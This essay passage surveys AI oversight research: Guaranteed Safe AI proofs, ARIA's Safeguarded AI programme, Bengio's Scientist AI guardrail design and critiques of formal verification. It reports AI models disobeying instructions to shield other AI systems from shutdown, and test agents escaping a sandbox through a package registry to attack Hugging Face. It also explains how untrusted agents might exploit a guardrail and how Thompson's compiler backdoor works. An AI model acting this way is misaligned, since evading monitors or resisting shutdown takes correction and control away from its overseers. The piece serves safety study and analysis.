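They also recommend monitoring the system after its release. If the disturbances are larger than the model allows, a monitor can hand control to a backup, such as a mechanical float valve. Simply switching the controller off could be dangerous, as it would be in a moving car.

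### What the guarantee depends on

The 0.6% bound holds relative to the world model and the specification. Dalrymple and his co-authors concede this and give a simple way to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for *n* steps should meet it in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

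In the tank example, the risk from model error has to be added to the 0.6% risk that the proof allows. If ε is 1 in 100,000 per minute, model error adds about 0.06 percentage points over an hour, and the total stays below 1%. If ε is 1 in 1,000, model error adds about 5.8 points, nearly ten times the risk that the proof allows. The proof cannot supply ε, which has to come from measurements or expert judgement.

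Proponents also concede that safety is hard to specify. "Harm" is a vague concept with disputed edge cases. A measurable substitute may track harm well in normal conditions but stop doing so when a powerful AI system optimises for the substitute. Learning the specification from human choices doesn't solve this, because many different sets of preferences can fit the same data.

Their main reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. The second argument seems weaker, since people may not be able to audit the models such a system uses.

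A guarantee can be useful without a broad definition of harm. Dalrymple and his co-authors propose starting with DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and with AI chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area.

### A proof with each piece of work

Scalable formal oversight is a related proposal that mostly avoids modelling the physical world. In *Proofs, Not Prayers*, von Hippel gives the example of asking an AI system to build a calculator app. The system must submit a proof that the app has the required properties, such as having no security vulnerabilities, and a theorem prover checks the proof. This resembles proof-carrying code, with an AI system as the untrusted supplier. The overseer reviews the required properties instead of reading all the code.

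Von Hippel, who co-founded a company that works on turning informal statements into formal ones, also includes monitors that enforce formal rules about what an AI system may access. He concedes that proofs won't stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon, because nobody knows how to state that requirement as something to prove. Proofs also cost more than having no safety system, and people who run openly available models on their own computers would have to choose to pay for them.

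### Why more capable AI could help

Writing formal proofs about software has traditionally taken a lot of specialist labour. If an AI system does this work more cheaply, developers can afford to verify more systems, and the program that checks the proofs can stay the same. By contrast, a human who reviews code directly has more to read as AI systems write more of it.

Dalrymple and his co-authors describe a way to train such an AI system. One model translates existing mathematics and computer science into formal statements, and a second model tries to prove them. Successful proofs become training data for the second model. If a proved statement is also useful in other proofs, as its informal version is, it helps train the first model. The AI system would work only with a theorem prover and a library of formal facts, so it would have little opportunity to affect or learn about the outside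 world.

AI companies may also want this kind of training for commercial reasons. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple argues that a proof checker gives feedback that is hard to game. A program can pass a set of tests by handling only the cases they contain, whereas a proof has to cover every case in the specification. A model could still exploit a badly written specification.

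AI systems could also propose specifications and find cases where two candidates disagree, but somebody still has to decide which one is right. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), expects trust to become concentrated in specifications and assumptions as proof-writing scales up. She also says that AI's usefulness in this work depends partly on how aligned and reliable it is. Easier proof-writing therefore leaves people with less to review, but they still have to review the specifications and assumptions, which the proof checker cannot check.

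### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that started in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. The programme's original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI agent operate only within agreed limits. AI systems would help experts build world models, search for proofs and train controllers that are easy to verify. Human teams would audit the world models, and a checker that had itself been proved correct would check the certificates.

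The plan had three technical areas, each aimed at a different objection. Researchers would build tools for describing real systems, to answer the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. They would train a controller that had a proved safety bound and outperformed uncertified ones, to show that such systems could compete. Finally, they would deploy a system in a field such as electricity grids or clinical trials, to show that organisations would adopt it.

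Dalrymple accepted verifiers at levels 7 to 9, so the programme's minimum was one level below what the 2024 framework requires for strong guarantees. He hoped a successful demonstration would help persuade countries and companies to use frontier AI only inside systems with safety guarantees. In his model, they could rationally agree to this if the research took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value along the way.

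ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area in November 2025, just before applications closed for its main £18 million award. Dalrymple told ARIA that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA redirected the money to the tools. The mathematician John Baez, who follows the programme from outside, reported in *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025) that all but a few of the theory teams were no longer part of the main project and could pursue their own ideas. The remaining researchers planned to write a 300-page account of the whole system by September 2026.

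ARIA then dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's page in mid-2026, explains that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available. A gatekeeper at the point of deployment can do little about models that anyone can run without it. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, also thought that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She turned the programme towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

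The programme's outputs so far include mathematical research, modelling software and preparatory studies. The Topos Institute has demonstrated CatColab, a tool for building formal models. The software company HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. *Safeguarded AI* (Vilkinsons, 2026) describes HASH's Petrinaut, an editor and simulator for Petri nets, which are diagrams of processes that run at the same time. None of these is the certified AI controller that the programme originally aimed to demonstrate.

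The new cybersecurity projects are closer to scalable formal oversight. "Blue teams" will use AI to build software components with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties, and a "red team" will attack the results. The first call offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per blue team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. On 3 December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page still listed the successful teams as yet to be announced. ARIA concedes in its call for proposals that proofs about software leave other ways to attack a system, and that these need their own defences.

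ARIA attributes these changes to faster AI progress and weaker prospects for agreement, rather than to a failed attempt to certify a physical system. The programme has therefore not yet tested whether its original approach would work for a system like an electricity grid. Ammann still hopes to apply it to such systems as the tools mature, by certifying a main controller together with its monitor and backup.

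## The case for a trained predictor without goals

To judge whether a lonely teenager can safely talk to a chatbot for a month, an overseer needs to forecast what the teenager will do afterward. Nobody has equations for this, as engineers do for a water tank, so the best forecasts will probably come from large neural networks that nobody can interpret. Some researchers think such a network could still end the oversight regress if its training gave it no goals.

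In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers build "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which finds and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. The essayist Gwern Branwen later replied that tools are under pressure to become agents, because an agent saves its owner the work of approving every step and can learn faster by choosing what to try next.

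Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has revived the idea in a form that leaves room for agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed "Scientist AI", and Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal that year to build it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument for its safety. The central part of the design is the Predictor, which only estimates probabilities. The Scaffold, ordinary program code that people can read, surrounds the Predictor and handles anything that requires action, such as searching a database.

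### Separating claims from facts

Bengio thinks today's language models pick up unintended goals in both main stages of training. They first learn to imitate human writing, and humans want to survive and to protect their friends. They are then trained to give answers that people rate highly, which can reward flattery or deception. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he cites experiments in which AI models disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He finds this behaviour easy to explain as imitation of humans but hard to explain as a way of earning reward.

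The Predictor would learn from the same raw text, but a process called contextualization would first label each record as either a fact or a communication act. Direct measurements, proved theorems and the outputs of computer programs count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a report that a particular source said something at a particular time. For instance, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward becomes a true record of what the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025.

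Developers then train the Predictor to explain these records. If a record reports that someone claimed X, one possible explanation must be that X is true, and the Predictor has to give that explanation a probability. Users can later ask how likely X is to be true, whereas Bengio argues that users of an ordinary language model can only find out what some person would say about X.

Suppose X is "the bridge is closed", with a 10% chance of being true before anyone speaks. A traffic warden reports a closure 80% of the time when the bridge is closed and 5% of the time when it is open. If the warden reports one, Bayes' rule gives

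$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = 0.64$$

If a prankster announces closures 80% of the time regardless of the facts, an announcement leaves the probability of a closure at 10%. It stays at 10% even if a thousand people merely repeat what the prankster said.

The Predictor is trained with a penalty score that reaches zero only when every answer matches the Bayesian posterior, the result of updating on all the available records. Bengio and his co-authors call such a predictor honest because its answers depend only on its starting assumptions, the data and the explanations it can represent. An honest answer in this sense can still be wrong. No computer can calculate the full posterior, so a real Predictor would only approximate it.

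### Training that ignores consequences

An accurate predictor can still influence events. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. Bengio and colleagues describe a simpler case, in which a counter moves one step left or right along a number line each turn and the published forecast influences the move. Forecasting a 70% chance of a step to the right makes the actual chance 70%, and the same is true of any forecast between 25% and 75%. All these forecasts are accurate, so a predictor could push the counter towards a chosen spot without making an error.

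The proposed remedy is consequence-invariant training. Training must not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what happens, or might happen, when people use its answers. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its answers, but its score depends only on how well those forecasts match the posterior.

The rule also applies to the developers, who may not choose one version over another because customers liked its results. They may add later observations to the data for a new training run, as long as they treat those observations like any other records. A company competing for customers would find this rule hard to follow.

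Bengio and colleagues also give the property a mathematical form. Let σ be any way of swapping possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor *Q* is consequence-invariant if, for every such swap,

$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)$$

where $Q(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to *y* in context *x*. On the number line, σ can exchange left and right. An invariant predictor that pushes the counter right from −3 must push it left from 3 just as strongly, so it cannot steer towards +5 from both places. It can still steer towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and his co-authors concede this, and they have not analysed how much protection such symmetries would give in realistic cases. They also require the property only of the training process, since a half-trained predictor will almost certainly break the symmetry through ordinary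 errors.

### The guardrail

Before the Scaffold releases an answer, it asks the Predictor how likely some specified harm *H* would be if it released the answer, and how likely if it withheld it. It withholds the answer if

$$\text{logit}\,Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \text{logit}\,Q(H \mid \text{withhold}) \ge \alpha$$

where logit *p* is the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and α is a threshold that the designers choose.

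In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether a recipe would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives a 55% probability that it would, and a 30% probability that releasing this answer would lead to harm. If the probability of harm without the answer is 1%, releasing it raises the odds from 1:99 to 3:7, a factor of about 42, or 3.7 in log-odds, so the Scaffold withholds it. If the probability without the answer is 29%, the log-odds rise by only 0.05, and with α at 0.1 the Scaffold would release it. The rule measures how much the answer adds to the risk, and is based on the assumption that withholding an answer is the cautious choice.

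Small increases can accumulate, as with the water tank's hourly approvals, so Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit, $A_{\text{safe}}$, for the whole deployment. The rule for single answers does not guarantee that even the exact posterior would stay within this limit behind the guardrail, so they have to assume that it would.

### The safety bound

For the theorem, a Predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of *H* by more than $A_{\text{safe}}$, as judged by the exact posterior. The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates, so a dangerous Predictor typically has to underestimate harm in the cases that matter. Theorem 5.26 bounds the probability that training has produced a dangerous Predictor at step *t*:

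$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Bengio and colleagues sort the predictors that random initialization could produce into bands by penalty score. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how much training can multiply that share. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band, and training multiplies the share by at most 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

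The proof takes a few lines. After training, the dangerous share in each band is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$, so the average over all the bands cannot exceed that product. It is harder to show that the product is small, and Bengio and his co-authors concede that neither factor can be computed directly in practice.

They argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because serious harm requires many errors that fit together. Suppose a predictor answers 20 safety questions and gets exactly 5 wrong. There are 15,504 possible sets of 5 errors, and a harmful plan that needs one particular set succeeds in only 1 of them. A plan that needs only one particular error succeeds in a quarter of them, so the argument gives little reassurance about harms that a single mistake could cause.

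In a larger example from Bengio and colleagues, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot. Harming 100 users would take 100 wrong judgements per user. If each judgement has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 10,000 are wrong is $10^{-20{,}000}$. They call the 1% figure illustrative and point out that the theorem does not assume independent errors.

The number could be very different if the errors are not independent. A Predictor that generally fails to recognise slow emotional manipulation could make all 10,000 errors because of that one blind spot, so the chance of making them all is just the chance of having the blind spot. The theorem counts such a Predictor as dangerous if the exact posterior would have recognised the risk. $R_{\text{shell}}$ therefore has to include blind spots as well as secret plans, and it may be far larger than the count suggests. Bengio and colleagues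 identify a related weakness in an appendix: dangerous predictors may not be rare if the errors they need barely affect the penalty score.

Bengio and colleagues expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because no training signal favours dangerous predictors, which leaves only accidental correlations. This argument is more convincing for secret plans than for blind spots, because a network can score fairly well by learning common patterns and neglecting rare hazards. They try to prevent this by requiring safety questions to make up a minimum share of the training.

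They also propose testing the bound by searching narrow bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but finding none would not prove it. Sampling will also be difficult, because a randomly initialized network has learned nothing and will almost never land in the bands that contain useful predictors.

A weaker result does not require the assumption about $C_{\text{bad}}$. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the exact posterior, and its guarded deployment becomes as safe as the posterior's. But this result describes the limit of ideal training, and in practice people would be using an imperfect Predictor.

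### What the bound leaves out

Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. If the data contain no sign of a new hazard, the posterior misses it, and the theorem does not cover the resulting harm. They also exclude deliberate misuse, hostile queries, agents built on the Predictor, and interactions between several Predictors. Designers still have to choose *H*. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve alignment by itself, but they argue that *H* need not be perfect because their design uses it only in the guardrail and the safety analysis.

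These exclusions matter because Scientist AI's first use would be to oversee other AI systems. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio suggests using it to reject dangerous inputs or outputs of untrusted agents. LawZero's research director, Iulian Serban, calls it "the ideal solution" for this in the organization's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

But an untrusted agent can look for actions that even an honest guardrail misjudges, just as an AI system could learn which faulty proofs an AI reviewer accepts.

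Bengio recognises this danger in the 80,000 Hours interview and compares it to jailbreaking. He answers that the Predictor can also estimate how reliable its own answers are, so the system can reject questions it handles poorly. He would eventually train the agent and the guardrail together, which he thinks would remove the conflict between them. Joint training would not help a guardrail that watches another company's agent.

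### Could goals arise anyway?

A network might develop goals that nobody rewarded. Predicting people requires some model of how they plan, and a network that can model planning might start to plan for itself. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would have to reveal its plans or make coordinated errors. For difficult questions, a component called the Explainer proposes relevant statements in plain language, and the Predictor gives each a probability. People can read these statements and look for signs of a hidden agent. If the planning does not appear in the statements, the network has to carry out its plans through errors that raise the penalty score, and predictors with the pattern of errors needed to do this should be rare.

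The second half of this reply relies on $R_{\text{shell}}$ and $C_{\text{bad}}$ being small, so it adds no independent support. The first half depends on how much of the network's knowledge the Explainer can put into words. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows rather than what people would say, and Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that they have only partly solved it. According to a summary of his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio expects a highly confident answer to be trustworthy even though the system might withhold knowledge.

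*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a short LessWrong post about the 2025 proposal, raises a different worry. If someone asks how to cure cancer, the answer might involve building an agent to do it. The guardrail could withhold that answer if the Predictor forecast the harm.

The post also argues that a system cannot learn what causes what without acting on the world or making causal assumptions. One commenter replied that such assumptions are easy to find, since causes usually come before their effects and people are usually right when they describe causes. In the 2026 design, people or the Scaffold can also run experiments, and the Predictor can use the results. This recovers some of the advantage Gwern saw in agents, but it puts more of the important decisions outside the part the theorem covers.

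### Building it in time

Contextualization so far exists only as a set of requirements. Somebody would have to build software that sorts an enormous amount of text into facts and claims. If that software includes a language model, people have to trust how it sorts the text too, and the oversight regress returns during data preparation. Bengio and colleagues would reduce the risk by labeling most ordinary sources as communication acts, which record only that someone said something.

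They also assume that the Predictor will learn to distinguish "X is true" from "people say X" even in subjects such as psychology, where the data contain few established facts. Researchers could test this by asking the Predictor about the same claim in both forms and checking whether its answers are consistent.

Critics also worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. 80,000 Hours's summary of the interview, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), puts LawZero's philanthropic funding at about $35 million and the cost of a frontier model in the billions. Bengio replies that his approach can reuse current architectures, training methods and much of the same data. He also argues that the stakes justify trying it without any guarantee of success. The stakes are a good reason to fund the research, but they don't make it more likely to arrive in time.

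LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to fine-tune existing models to behave more like Scientist AI, which would be quicker but would lose the mathematical guarantees.

The one experiment on LawZero's research page in late November 2026 tested ordinary language models. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activations at one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters often answered with perfect accuracy. This suggests that models might be able to notice signs of training, but the experiment did not test consequence-invariant training.

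In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia for training and evaluating the main components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

### What people would have to trust

If the regress stopped at Scientist AI, people would be trusting a network because of an argument about how its developers trained it. They could read the training code to confirm that it never rewards the network for the consequences of its outputs, but they could not read the finished network in the same way. Bengio and colleagues also admit that consequence-invariant training is difficult to certify from a system's behaviour.

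The Predictor's answers would also lack certificates. If it gives a 2% chance of disaster, no simple program can confirm that 2% is right. Overseers can compare its forecasts of common events with what happens, but they will have few disasters against which to check its disaster forecasts.

A trained predictor could, however, address questions that a proof checker cannot, such as what the teenager will do after a month with the chatbot. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining such a predictor with other controls that are at least partly independent of it. That seems sensible while nobody can quantify either factor in the product $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$.

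## The case that proof moves the problem elsewhere

People can check a proof line by line, unlike a predictor's forecast, but they still have to trust its assumptions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024) said in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that Guaranteed Safe AI's designers had not solved the problem but had "just moved it around a bit". Critics of program verification (proving that software meets a specification) made similar objections decades before anyone applied them to AI.

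### Proof as a social process

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that program verification was "bound to fail". They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem after colleagues have listened to the proof, referees have read it, and others have reworked it in their own terms and used the theorem elsewhere, not because somebody has derived it line by line from axioms. (Even this process can take years to expose a mistake. Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw.) A formal verification would get none of this attention, because even a small program can need dozens of pages of tedious steps that nobody wants to read.

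A proof checker answers most of this objection because it checks every line, however tedious the proof. De Millo and his co-authors considered automatic verifiers but thought formal proofs would be far too long for them. They predicted that a real-life program would only ever get the message "NOT VERIFIED". Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, gives a counterexample in seL4, the core of an operating system, which now has proofs covering all its functions. Such projects have been rare because they are expensive. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, guesses that only a few hundred people know how to write these proofs, but he expects AI to make verification mainstream.

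Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who answered the paper in a *Letter to the Editor* in 1979, later wrote that it contained excellent observations but set up a false choice between sensible engineering that ignores verification and a kind of verification that only naive enthusiasts wanted. De Millo and Lipton have not changed their minds. According to Computational Complexity's *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021), they defended the paper at an online debate where the moderator agreed with them.

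Some of their other arguments have held up better. People start with an informal idea of what they want, and a program is formal, so getting from one to the other takes an informal step that no proof covers. That step can be large. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, had more than 3,000 pay rates.

They added that a proof is only worth having if people derive the specification and the program independently. In practice, programmers revise each after seeing the other. The problem gets worse if a single AI system writes both. If it misreads a pay rule and repeats the mistake in both, the proof will still succeed.

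De Millo and colleagues also worried about what people do after a successful proof. The designers of Euclid, a programming language for verified programs, left out special error-handling features because verified programs should not contain errors. De Millo and colleagues compared this decision to the *Titanic*. But this is an argument against overconfidence, not against proof, since people can prove a controller safe and still keep the water tank's mechanical float valve.

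### Programs and physical machines

In *Program verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued that trying to prove programs correct confuses algorithms with running programs. People can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is part of a physical process, and people can only learn from experience how physical things behave. A cracked circuit board, for example, can ruin the output of a verified program. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

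In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili and eight other computer scientists called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said that nobody in the field had promised an absolute guarantee. In a reply printed below their letter, Fetzer said that Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, had done so. Hoare had written that all the consequences of running a program can, in principle, be found from its text "by means of purely deductive reasoning". Fetzer also conceded that a weaker, "relative" kind of verification applies to physical systems, although it is never conclusive. He objected to people who pursue verification in the false belief that it guarantees performance.

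The logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), replied that verification is applied mathematics. Engineers prove theorems about a mathematical model of a computer, and the theorems are useful to the extent that the model fits the machine. Nobody can prove that it fits, but the same is true in physics. Barwise thought people had better reasons than usual to trust models of computers, since people design computers and understand them fairly well. But he found that some defenders of verification confused the model with the machine, a mistake he called the Fallacy of Identification.

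Paulson argues that Fetzer's point works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. He asked Gerwin Klein how the seL4 team tests a system it has already verified. The team still tests the code it assumed to be correct in the proofs, configurations the proofs do not cover, speed and timing, and whether the interface does what its designers intended. Paulson says the evidence suggests that bugs do not appear in the verified code. If so, the gap between model and machine is real but small for a well-understood computer, and engineers know roughly where to look for the remaining failures.

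### A compiler that hides its own sabotage

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how someone could sabotage a program without leaving any trace in its source code. His example was the C compiler, which turns C source code into machine code.

1. He altered the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this.
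2. He added a second alteration, which recognised the compiler's own source code and inserted both alterations into the new compiler.
3. He compiled the altered source, installed the result, and put the clean source back.

From then on, anyone who recompiled the compiler from its clean source got another sabotaged compiler. Nobody could find the secret password by reading the source of either program.

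The same trick would work on a proof checker. A sabotaged compiler could detect the test for a negation in the toy checker's Strike rule and leave it out of the machine code. Anyone reading the source would see the test, but the running checker would accept a proof of False.

David A. Wheeler's doctoral dissertation describes a countermeasure called diverse double-compiling. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's clean source with an unrelated second compiler, then uses the resulting program to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been altered and always turns the same source into the same machine code, the final result should match the suspect compiler's executable bit for bit. A hidden alteration would show up as a difference, unless the second compiler contained it too.

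Another defence is to verify the machine code that runs, as the proofs for Milawa and Candle do, so that a compiler cannot secretly change what the checker does. But Thompson pointed out that someone could plant the same kind of sabotage in a processor's microcode, which those proofs don't cover. An overseer can make such an attack much harder by checking a proof with several programs, built with different compilers and run on different processors.

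The subtitle of Thompson's lecture suggests that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more than trusting a statement that it is free of Trojan horses. An overseer can't rely on that trust if untrusted AI systems write the compiler, and so has good reason to keep those systems away from the tools that build the checker.

### One example or every case

*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains why a machine can confirm a mathematical proof more easily than it can confirm that a system is safe. The paper compares two events in which a model proposed candidates and a mechanical check picked out the ones that worked. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In October, OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models, many of them with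 Lean proofs.

Let *R*(*a*, *w*) be any check that a program can always finish, where *a* is a problem and *w* is a candidate answer. Logicians distinguish two forms of statement:

$$\Sigma_1:\ \exists w\, R(a,w) \qquad\qquad \Pi_1:\ \forall w\, R(a,w)$$

The Σ₁ form means that some *w* passes the check, so one example settles it. "This theorem has a proof" is such a statement, and the proof is the example. The Π₁ form means that every *w* passes. If Viol(*P*, *x*, *s*) means that program *P* has broken a safety rule after running on input *x* for *s* steps, then *P* is safe when

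$$\forall x\, \forall s\ \neg\text{Viol}(P,x,s)$$

Even a million failed attacks do not establish the claim that no attack can work, because a single success would refute that claim. Attackers and mathematicians are therefore both looking for an example, while a defender needs to know something about every case.

No general method can sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones, because it would also solve the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose a tool always recognised unsafe programs. Given any program *M*, someone could write a new one that runs *M* in a harmless simulation and, if *M* ever stops, deletes a protected file. The new program is unsafe exactly when *M* stops, so the tool would solve the halting problem.

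A more capable AI system does not remove this limit. Suppose a model tries a limited number of attacks on each program and reports "no attack found" if they all fail. Kang and Kim prove that it must miss infinitely many unsafe programs if its attacks and stopping point are computable. If it missed only finitely many, someone could list them in a table, and the model and table together would sort every program correctly, which the halting argument rules out. A better model finds more attacks, but its failure to find one still doesn't show that none exists.

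Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory, but real computers have a fixed amount, so in principle someone could check every state a real machine can reach. This is impractical because just 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

A sandbox, which isolates a program and blocks forbidden actions, does not avoid the problem either, because the defender needs to know that every way out passes through the monitor. In July the agents got out through the one component with limited internet access, a package registry used for downloading software.

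People can still prove that a particular program is safe, because Turing's theorem only rules out a single method that works for all programs. The usual proof relies on an invariant, a property that holds at the start, still holds after every step and rules out any violation. For the water tank, staying within 20 cm of the target is an invariant if no disturbance exceeds 10 cm, so the water level stays in that range for as long as the controller runs.

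Finding such a proof is a search for an example, a task AI systems are increasingly good at. The search can fail even when the program is safe, because some true safety statements have no proof in a given theory. A gatekeeper would then reject a harmless program. Kang and Kim therefore advise developers to design a system from the start so that they can prove it safe before deployment.

### What a safety proof depends on

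Kang and Kim list four conditions that must hold, in addition to a verifier accepting a safety proof, before anyone can conclude that the deployed system is safe.

| Condition | What can happen if it fails | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier is sound | It accepts something that is not a proof | Mathematical |
| The theory is consistent | A false safety statement has a proof | Mathematical |
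| The definitions are adequate | The theorem is true but does not mean "safe" | A judgement about meaning |
| The model fits the deployed system | The model is safe and the system is not | Empirical |

The soundness of the verifier and the consistency of the theory are themselves Π₁ statements. Lean's developers had to fix several soundness bugs in 2026, so the verifier's soundness can't be taken for granted. But people can at least try to prove it mathematically, as Milawa's developers did.

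If a theory is consistent, its safety proofs are correct, even though it can still prove false statements of other kinds. Suppose a theory proves that *P* is safe, but *P* breaks a rule on some input after 500 steps. Those 500 steps are a finite calculation, which any theory with basic arithmetic can reproduce. The theory would then prove both that *P* is safe and that it isn't, so it would be inconsistent. This helps the overseer because every proof in the same theory depends on the same consistency statement, whereas the safety of each new program is a new question.

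Mathematics cannot settle the other two conditions. Someone has to read the definitions and decide whether "no violation" covers what people fear, and someone has to compare the model with the running system. In its July tests, OpenAI treated the package registry as a place to fetch software, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim point out that a proof about the tested model would have been valid and the agents would still have escaped.

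They say that pure mathematics needs only the first three conditions, because nobody deploys a theorem. That is true of the theorem, but the proof checker is a deployed program that depends on a compiler and a processor, so Thompson's and Fetzer's arguments apply to it even when the theorem is only about numbers.

### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library that about a million developers use. He likes formal verification but thinks its advocates in AI safety promise too much. One of his objections is that nobody can usefully verify a neural network with billions of parameters. Treating the network's rounded numbers as exact would simplify the task, but he says the conclusions would then be irrelevant to the real network. This objection defeats any plan to prove things about a large model's weights. It mostly doesn't apply to Guaranteed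 Safe AI, because the verifier in that framework checks what the model proposes, such as the tank controller, and doesn't need to check how the model came up with it.

He also attacks a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro for provably safe DNA synthesisers. As he reads it, the machines would have to prove that each sequence is harmless to humans, which he says would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The reply is that the proposal assumed a list of sequences that a safety board had already approved, so the machine would only need to prove that it makes nothing outside the list. That is much easier to prove, but the board now has to get the biology right when it approves sequences.

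Other defenders suggest refusing any DNA sequence whose proteins could help a virus enter a human cell. This rule doesn't require simulating a whole human body, though they accept that it would block some useful gene therapies. It would also miss a gene for a toxin, so it supports a narrower claim than "this DNA is safe".

A proof about software can leave out much of what determines whether a space mission succeeds. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their proofs did not cover the descent itself or faulty transistors in the computer. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from 50% to about 40%, which is worth having but does not guarantee a safe landing.

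Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI answer that a world model can allow for a range of possibilities, as the tank's model could allow for a range of household water use. If the range includes everything that can happen, they call the model a sound overapproximation. Critics doubt that anyone can build a model that is both sound and narrow enough to allow any interesting proof.

The water tank illustrates their worry. Suppose a burst main can shift the level by 60 cm a minute rather than 10. Even with the controller halving the deviation every minute, three bad minutes in a row take it to 60, 90 and then 105 cm, which is outside the safe region. The proof fails if the engineers allow for burst mains and succeeds if they leave them out, but then the tank may still overflow. Being better at writing proofs does not help them choose, because the choice depends on facts about the pipes.

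This objection applies to any proof about the physical world, but how much it matters depends on the domain. Engineers have measurements and decades of experience with pumps and electricity grids, but defenders of Guaranteed Safe AI concede that it is a poor fit for chatbots and anything else that depends on what individual people do. Critics reply that advocates cite dangerous general-purpose AI to show why guarantees matter, then switch to well-understood, closed domains to show that guarantees are possible. That complaint seems fair against claims that proof is the only route to safe AI, but it has little force against someone who only wants a verified controller for a pumping station.

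Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent their time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen. A formal model is only as good as its list of dangers, so its builders need to do threat modelling anyway, even if, as supporters argue, the model makes its assumptions explicit.

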